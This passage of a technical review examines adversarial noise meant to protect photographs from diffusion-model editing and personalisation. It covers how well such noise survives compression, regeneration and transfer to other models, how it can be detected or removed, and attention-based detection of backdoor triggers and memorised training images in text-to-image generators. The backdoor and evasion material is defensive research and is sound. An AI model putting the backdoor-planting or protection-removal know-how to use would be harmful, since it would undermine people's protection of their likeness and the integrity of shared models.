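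According to the formula for the mask, the program remakes the mask from the protected photograph's map as the noise builds up and changes that map. Suppose a map has four positions with weights 0.12, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and the mask marks the first. The loss is 0.0144 − 0.0048, or 0.0096. If the noise moves the peak to the second position and the mask stays in place, the loss falls to −0.016. But if the program remakes the mask, the mask marks the second position and the loss returns to 0.0096. The program would then start to push attention away from the second position, where it had just moved it. In practice, this may flatten the map more than it redirects attention. Making the mask from the clean photograph would avoid the problem.

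Zhang and colleagues tested 200 pictures. They computed the noise for each picture with one edit prompt, then also tried five new prompts. All protections had a budget of 0.03. The table gives the LPIPS distance between the edited original and the edited protected picture, so a higher value is better for the owner.

| Editing model | Semantic Attack, known prompt | DANP, known prompt | Semantic Attack, new prompts | DANP, new prompts |
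|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.463 | 0.486 | 0.440 | 0.465 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.579 | 0.622 | 0.532 | 0.549 |
| HQ-Edit | 0.696 | 0.717 | 0.666 | 0.685 |

DANP did better than Semantic Attack and six other protections on all three models, but the margins are small. On InstructPix2Pix with the known prompt, a protection that doesn't target the maps reached 0.479. DANP's protected photographs also had the highest LPIPS distance from their originals in all three tests, though often by only a little, so part of the gain may come from slightly more visible noise.

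Another test on InstructPix2Pix separated the two parts of the method. The noise-prediction term alone scored 0.451, the attention term alone 0.482 and both together 0.486, so the attention term evidently contributes most of the effect. It beat Semantic Attack by 0.019 on its own, but the two differ both in how they make the mask and in what they do outside it, so the gain may or may not come from raising attention outside the mask. Varying λ between 0.5 and 8 made almost no difference, but the test didn't include zero, which would have switched off the second term.

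Results that are far from the intended edit can also affect the owner in very different ways. When the prompt asked for purple grass, the whole protected picture turned purple, and nobody would mistake it for a photograph. When the prompt asked for storm clouds over the sea, the model turned the sea into a field of grass and removed the boat. A third edit, meant to imitate a painter's style, changed two men into women. All three count as successes, but the last two changed the picture in ways nobody asked for, which may not reassure the people in it.

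### The map or the layer's output?

In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) target the cross-attention output (the attention weights multiplied by the values) instead of the map. They consider this a more direct way to control what the model identifies in a picture.

One method computes a single noise pattern for all photographs, so an owner only has to add it and needs no graphics card. The pattern should make any photograph look to the model like a chosen target, such as the footballer Ronaldo. One term of the objective brings the outputs for the noisy photograph close to those for a real image of the target, both with the prompt "Ronaldo". A second term uses the photograph's own prompt and pushes the outputs for the noisy version away from those for the clean version. Both terms are summed over the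 blocks of the U-Net.

Since the prompt is the same on both sides of each comparison, so are the values. The difference between two outputs is therefore

A′V − AV = (A′ − A)V

where A and A′ are the tables of weights before and after the change. The noise still works entirely through the weights. What changes is how much each weight counts.

The earlier example in which "start", "cat" and "mat" had values of 0.1, 1 and 5 shows why this could help. Suppose the noise moves a weight of 0.1 away from "start":

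| Weight moves to | Squared change in the map | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| mat | 0.02 | 0.49 |

A program that measures only the map treats both changes as equal, although the second alters the output more than five times as much. A program that measures the output would choose the second. The difference matters in Stable Diffusion because the start token holds so much of the weight, and moving weight between tokens with similar values has little effect on the output. In principle, the output is the better target if the aim is to disturb the whole layer rather than the location of one word.

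Example maps from Lee and colleagues fit this account. Without the noise, the maps showed no clear region for "Ronaldo" and strong attention on the photographs' actual content, such as a cow. With the noise, the map for "Ronaldo" had a sharp bright region, and the map for the original content lost its focus. Targeting the output necessarily changed the maps too. Lee and colleagues also report that their single noise pattern matches or beats several protections that compute noise for each photograph, even under a tighter limit on the noise. Those protections differ from theirs in much more than whether they target the maps or the output, so the result supports the method as a whole more than it supports targeting the output.

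The results of the other groups are mixed. Anti-Diffusion's map term barely helped with a generic prompt, as one would expect if the map were a poor target, but it did help when the prompt fitted the photograph. In DANP, the map was an effective target and worked better than the U-Net's noise prediction, which is closer to the finished picture than the attention output is. In AdvPaint, targeting the attention inputs also worked better than targeting the noise-prediction error on the same inpainting model. A target nearer the end of the calculation is evidently not always better, so the argument for targeting the attention output has to depend on the weighting by values.

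CoPSAM could count for either side. Its text describes maps of single tokens, but its formula for the map includes the multiplication by V, which would make it an output. The contribution of one token is its map multiplied by its value, so the cosine between two such contributions is

cos(map of "ktn", map of "man") × cos(value of "ktn", value of "man")

At any training step, noise in the photograph can change only the first factor. Under either interpretation, the noise has to make the two maps differ, and the improvement over CAAT suggests that this helps.

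## Can such perturbations be noticed or removed, and do they carry over to other models?

Confining noise to a face makes it easier to locate. Stable Diffusion is publicly available, so anyone with the photograph can compute the cross-attention map for "woman", apply a common threshold and get roughly the mask the owner used. A personal token such as "sks" has no useful map until someone fine-tunes a model on the person, but an ordinary face detector can find the face without a map.

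An inspector can also compare the face with the clean background. Suppose neighbouring pixels in smooth areas of a photograph vary by about 2 units, and the protective noise adds an independent variation of 8. A smooth cheek then varies by √(2² + 8²), or about 8.2 units, about four times as much as the wall behind it. If the noise covered the whole picture, the cheek and the wall would both vary by 8.2, and the inspector would need other photographs from the same camera to see that this is unusual. The difference would be harder to see on fur or a patterned shirt.

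Someone who has found the noise can also remove it from the face alone and leave the rest of the picture sharp. The background has no protection of its own, so someone misusing the picture can put the person in a different room, or replace the person and erase the noise in the process, as in AdvPaint's inpainting tests. These are inferences from how masks work, not experimental results.

The nearest evidence comes from LightShed, a system that detects protective noise. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that LightShed is trained on pairs of clean and protected pictures, which anyone can produce because the protection tools are public. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies it to pictures treated with Glaze, which is meant to stop generators from imitating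 an artist's style, and Nightshade, which is meant to disrupt the training of large models. For each picture, LightShed returns a detection score and an estimate of the noise. A good estimate would presumably show the outline of a mask too, but neither Glaze nor Nightshade confines its noise with an attention map, so these results don't show how much a mask raises the risk of detection.

### How well artists' tools held up

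*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough independent test of protective noise against people who try to get around it. The team used Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to protect pictures by ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated new ones from ten prompts. Five people then compared the style and quality of each result with those of a picture from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals.

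The success rate is the share of judgements that preferred the imitation made from protected pictures. A rate of 50 per cent means that the protection made no difference, and very good protection would bring the rate close to zero. The most effective of four methods had a median rate above 40 per cent against each of the three tools. It only processes the pictures with freely available software before fine-tuning. A more complicated method that uses the model's internals was not clearly better.

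Glaze was weak even when nobody tried to remove the noise. In about 30 per cent of judgements, people preferred the imitation made from protected pictures to the one made from unprotected pictures, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10 per cent. Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to the fine-tuning script. They used a standard one, which differed from the Glaze team's mainly in software library, model and settings, none of which a picture's owner can control.

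The Glaze team objected that the evaluation of IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, relied on automatic measures, and that the method worked poorly on contemporary artists, whose work the generator has barely learned. Hönig and colleagues therefore used human judges and tested both historical and contemporary artists. Their best method did about equally well on the two groups (42.2 and 43.5 per cent, respectively). The Glaze team then released Glaze 2.1, which targets the methods in that study. According to *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on another removal method, the team claimed that the new version was more resistant and pointed out that cleaning also lowers the quality of the pictures somewhat. *GLEAN* reports promising results against version 2.1 as well.

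Updating the protective noise can't help pictures that are already online, since somebody may have kept the old copies. This is a serious problem for any protective noise, and masking doesn't solve it.

The study is limited by its use of paid online workers as judges, because most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. Protection also varied a lot from one artist to another. None of the three tools uses attention maps, although DDAP builds on Anti-DreamBooth. Later work also suggests that removing the noise doesn't take specialist software. Pleimling and colleagues found that generic image-to-image models removed protections better than INSIGHT, a purpose-built tool guided by clean reference pictures.

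### Compression, resizing and regeneration

Many websites routinely compress and resize pictures, so protective noise has to survive this even if nobody is trying to remove it. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) measured how much effectiveness several protections lost, including their own, PDM. They protected four photographs of each of ten people with a budget of 12/255, altered the results, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the altered photographs.

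The score in the table is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by the identity similarity of those faces. Lower scores are better for the owner. The last column gives scores for photographs that someone misusing them has regenerated with an upscaling model.

| Protection | Unaltered | JPEG | Half size | WebP | Blur | Regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.437 | 0.400 | 0.408 |
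| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.408 | 0.404 | 0.453 | 0.416 | 0.413 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.404 | 0.386 | 0.440 | 0.365 | 0.404 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.399 | 0.366 | 0.420 | 0.379 | 0.409 |
| CAAT | 0.334 | 0.387 | 0.418 | 0.434 | 0.415 | 0.410 |
| MetaCloak | 0.321 | 0.338 | 0.339 | 0.404 | 0.323 | 0.413 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.221 | 0.165 | 0.411 |

PhotoGuard, which acts on the latent, keeps only about 5 per cent of its advantage over unprotected photographs after ordinary JPEG compression (0.012, down from 0.234). PDM keeps 88 per cent of its advantage under JPEG, 71 per cent at half size and 64 per cent under WebP. CAAT, the protection built around the cross-attention matrices, has only a small advantage to begin with and none after resizing. The scores for unprotected photographs range from 0.400 to 0.437 with no obvious pattern, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 in this table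 may be due to chance.

The two protections that survive such changes best were designed to withstand them. MetaCloak computes its noise while applying random transformations to the picture, which takes nearly 28 minutes per photograph. PDM is a small diffusion model that generates the noise in about one second. Its training included JPEG compression, resizing and added noise, and rewarded only protection that survived them. Without these changes in training, PDM's score under JPEG was 0.209 instead of 0.123. PDM's results under WebP and blur are more convincing because its training included neither.

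PDM doesn't use attention maps at all. Its objective concerns the residual r, the difference between the noise that the U-Net predicts and the noise actually added:

L = −⟨r_p, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

where r_p is the residual for the protected photograph and r_t an average residual for one fixed target picture. Minimising L pushes the errors for every photograph in the same direction. Simply making the errors as large as possible, without a direction, gave larger errors but much weaker protection, with a score of 0.346 against 0.069 under otherwise equal conditions. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning learns a consistent error and averages out inconsistent ones. The same may apply to attention targets, since a term that only makes a map different leaves the direction of the change open.

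This comparison favors PDM in two ways. PDM's developers ran it, and PDM's noise was somewhat more visible than that of the other protections, with a PSNR of 33.6 decibels compared with about 34.5 to 35.5. A weaker version at 35.1 decibels still protected unaltered photographs far better than the others, but the compression test used the full-strength noise.

No protection in the table kept a clear advantage after regeneration. Attacks on classifiers seem to remain more effective after this kind of cleaning, since ObjectAdv still had a success rate above 60 per cent under DiffPure. However, an attacker needs only one wrong label, whereas the owner of a photograph needs the noise to spoil a whole round of training.

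Other designs try to avoid the problem, including two described in the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026). DCT-Shield places its noise in the frequency components that JPEG uses. GuardDoor relies on the company running the generator to build the protection into the generator's encoder, so it would do nothing against someone who runs an open model at home.

None of these tests covers noise confined by an attention mask. JPEG compression and blur act on small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they should weaken noise on a face about as much whether or not the background also has noise. Masking would then make little difference to how much of the face noise remains, though this is also a guess.

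### What the map of a personal token shows

An owner could also use the maps to inspect a protected photograph before publishing it. Jia, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *DLADiff*, published four pairs of conditions that suggest how this might work, all for the token "sks":

| Photograph | Model | Map of "sks" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Before fine-tuning | No clear focus |
| Clean | Fine-tuned on clean photographs | Eyes, nose and mouth |
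| Protected | Fine-tuned on clean photographs | Clearly different, focus disrupted |
| Generated after protection | – | No clear focus |

The second row shows that personalisation ties the token to the parts of the face that identify a person. The third row uses the same model and changes only the photograph, so the noise must have caused the difference.

DLADiff computes its noise partly to produce this effect. It first fine-tunes one model on clean photographs and keeps it fixed, while a second model keeps learning from the noisy ones. The noise then has to increase

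‖C_fixed(x) − C_learning(x + δ)‖² + ‖S_fixed(x) − S_learning(x + δ)‖²

where C stands for the cross-attention maps and S for the self-attention maps. In other words, the noise keeps the second model away from the attention pattern of a model that has learned the face properly. Earlier protections took their maps from a model that had not yet learned it, and whose map for "sks" therefore had no focus to disrupt. This resembles what Zheng and colleagues found with Anti-Diffusion, whose map term helped only when the text encoding fitted the photograph.

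On portraits from CelebA-HQ, DreamBooth produced faces with an identity similarity of 0.58 without protection and 0.10 with DLADiff. The similarity rose to 0.16 without the fixed model and to 0.28 without the alternating training, so the comparison of maps helps, but less than the alternating training does. On VGGFace2, the similarity with DLADiff was 0.26, hardly lower than Mist's 0.27, and Mist did better with a different prompt.

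The maps' evidence about inspection consists only of example pictures, without measurements. A scattered map for "sks" is also ambiguous, because the first row shows one for a clean photograph and a model that hasn't learned the token. An owner could tell the cases apart by fine-tuning a model on clean photographs of themselves. But Jia and colleagues did not test whether photographs with more scattered maps are better protected, which an owner would need to know before trusting the check.

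### Backdoors

Unusual maps have proved more useful for finding problems in the generator itself, such as backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model before sharing it. When the prompt contains a trigger, which may be an odd character or an ordinary word such as "latte", the model generates a picture the attacker chose, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, noticed that a trigger makes the maps of all the words in the prompt look alike. In a normal picture, "cat" and "mat" are bright in different places. If the trigger alone determines the picture, the other words have nothing of their own to mark. The simpler of their two tests measures how far the maps are from their average:

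F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

where Mᵢ is the map of token i, M̄ the average map and L the number of tokens. A prompt counts as suspicious if F is below a threshold. Take two words and four positions, with weights of 0.12, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 for "cat" and 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.12 for "mat". F is then about 0.057. If a trigger changes the second map to 0.10, 0.04, 0.04, 0.06, F drops to 0.014. F would also drop if both maps merely became dimmer, so a low value isn't proof of a backdoor.

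The second test trains a classifier on how the maps vary together, using 3,000 normal prompts and 3,000 with triggers. It separated the two groups more cleanly than the first. The best detection result was an F1 score of 88.9 per cent, which combines the share of triggers found with the share of alarms that were correct. To locate the trigger, the program splits a suspicious prompt in half, checks which half still produces the same picture, and repeats. This method had an F1 score of 86.4 per cent.

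The tests covered two kinds of backdoor, one in the text encoder and one in small additions to the U-Net. The second was harder to detect with the simpler test. The classifier learned from these same kinds, so its success with new ones is less certain. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) presents a backdoor designed to be harder to detect. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how attention changes across the denoising steps, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged it.

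### Memorised training images

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion reproduce a picture from its training data almost exactly. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, found that such prompts can be recognised from the attention weights. Their method averages each token's weight over all positions in the image, which discards where the attention falls and keeps only how it is divided among the tokens.

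For ordinary prompts, the start token received more than 80 per cent of the attention on average. For memorised prompts it received much less, and certain words or the tokens after the prompt took over. Ren and colleagues measured this with the entropy

E = −Σᵢ aᵢ · ln(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the average weight of token i. With three tokens and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, E is 0.39. With 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 it is 0.94. Memorised prompts therefore have a higher entropy late in the run, even though their attention concentrates on a few trigger tokens, because the usual concentration on the start token is stronger still.

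One version of the test uses only the first denoising step and a single layer. The table shows the share of memorised prompts it found when it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of non-memorised prompts.

| Model | First step only | Time | Last fifth of the steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.0% | 0.12 s | 99.7% | 1.7 s |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 97.7% | 0.28 s | 88.1% | 4.2 s |

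Most of these rates are very high, but the test may have been easy. The memorised prompts came from an existing collection, and ChatGPT wrote the 500 others. If the two groups differed in length or style, the way attention was divided could reflect those differences as well as memorisation.

Ren and colleagues also changed the attention weights, blocking the end and padding tokens and raising the score of the start token. The similarity between generated and training pictures fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3, which adds to the evidence that cross-attention does more than reflect the picture. For some prompts, blocking the end and padding tokens was enough. *Padding Tone* had found that replacing the padding hardly changed ordinary pictures in Stable Diffusion 2, so either memorised prompts are an exception or the end token accounts for the effect.

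*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) replaces this fixed rule with one that detects unusual peaks in each prompt's attention and redistributes only those. It also compares model architectures and finds that the signs of memorisation are less uniform than the earlier work suggested.

### Other versions of Stable Diffusion, and other ways of copying a face

A protection that survives every kind of compression may still fail against a different generator from the one it was computed on. Park and colleagues computed noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned three models on the same protected faces. The table shows how much each protection lowered the score from the compression test, relative to unprotected photographs. A minus sign means the score rose.

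| Protection | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 58% | 58% | −4% |
| ACE | 45% | 31% | −6% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 24% | 26% | −5% |
| CAAT | 18% | 20% | −3% |
| PDM | 83% | 83% | 30% |

Apart from ACE, the protections work about as well on version 2.1 as on 1.5. On SDXL, only PDM still has any effect, and that effect is much smaller. SDXL also uses a U-Net with cross-attention, so the type of attention can't explain the drop. But its autoencoder and text encoders are different, and its U-Net is larger. Park and colleagues suggest that noise fitted to the latents of version 1.5 loses effect because SDXL's features differ from those the noise was computed for.

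Noise computed on Stable Diffusion 2.1 also works on 1.5, often better than on 2.1, which is consistent with DDAP's earlier mismatch test. With DLADiff, identity similarity was 0.10 on 2.1 and 0.03 on 1.5, and the four other protections compared showed the same pattern.

Someone misusing a photo can also avoid fine-tuning by using tools such as IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID, which pass a single photo through a face-recognition network and feed the result to the generator through extra cross-attention layers. Jia and colleagues found that Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and two other protections barely affected this network. Similarity scores from this network for protected and original faces were 0.95 to 0.97. DLADiff therefore adds a second layer of noise, aimed at face-recognition networks and confined to the face region. With IP-Adapter FaceID, DLADiff lowered the similarity of the generated faces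 from about 0.40 to 0.04. It uses a face detector instead of an attention mask to place this noise, and limiting the noise to the face makes sense because the recognition network processes only that region.

### Transformer generators

FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model based on FLUX, generates a new picture from a photograph and an instruction. In its joint attention, the tokens of the text, the new picture and the photograph can all attend to each other. The photograph therefore supplies its own keys and values, whereas in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers it can only influence the queries.

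Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried the standard approach on this model, computing noise that raises the training error. The edited pictures became slightly blurred and oddly lit, but the person remained recognisable. Then, without any noise, they directly removed the attention from the new picture to the photograph. The model ignored the photograph and followed only the text, which shows that the person's likeness reaches the new picture through this attention.

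Their protection, DeContext, makes noise that weakens the same connection. It minimises

r = average over positions q of Σₖ A_qk

where q runs over the new picture, k over the photograph, and A is the table of attention weights. If a position draws half of its blend from the photograph, it contributes 0.5. The program works on the noisiest denoising steps and on the first 25 of the model's 38 single-stream blocks, where the photograph matters most. Those blocks brought identity similarity down to 0.13, while targeting the 19 earlier double-stream blocks left it at 0.52.

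With the request "a photo of this person", DeContext reduced similarity from 0.79 to 0.12 on CelebA-HQ and from 0.78 to 0.16 on VGGFace2. With half as much noise allowed, similarity fell only to 0.36 and 0.40. It also varied with the request, from 0.07 for making the person angry to 0.36 for having them look in a mirror. DeContext protects the person's likeness, but the edited pictures still show a convincing face of someone else. Computing the noise took 800 steps on a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few owners of photographs have.

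DeContext gave similar results on Step1X-Edit, another transformer editor. Shen and colleagues say they applied it there with the same set-up, which probably means they computed new noise for that model. They list transfer to models the owner can't access as future work. The survey mentioned above names one other defence for this family, Flux-Guard, which protects faces against FLUX-style editing.

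Shen and colleagues call older protections designed for U-Nets useless against transformer editors. Their main comparison doesn't test this, because it appears to run each protection against the model it was made for (Anti-DreamBooth, AdvDM and CAAT against DreamBooth, and FaceLock against InstructPix2Pix). A proper test would add noise computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1 to photographs, then use FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 to edit them or train either model on them. Published figures for this are hard to find, and Park and colleagues say it is still an open question whether protections transfer to newer kinds of model.

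The one indirect measurement comes from Park and colleagues, who tried to clean protected photographs by having FLUX redraw them before fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the redrawn versions. The score was 0.373 for PDM and 0.376 for MetaCloak, against 0.389 for unprotected photographs, while PhotoGuard, Anti-DreamBooth and CAAT scored higher than no protection. FLUX must therefore have kept the identity of the faces largely intact despite the noise. Redrawing a photograph is easier than editing it or learning a face from it. Still, together with the failures on SDXL, this result gives an owner little reason to expect noise made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to stop a transformer from doing either.
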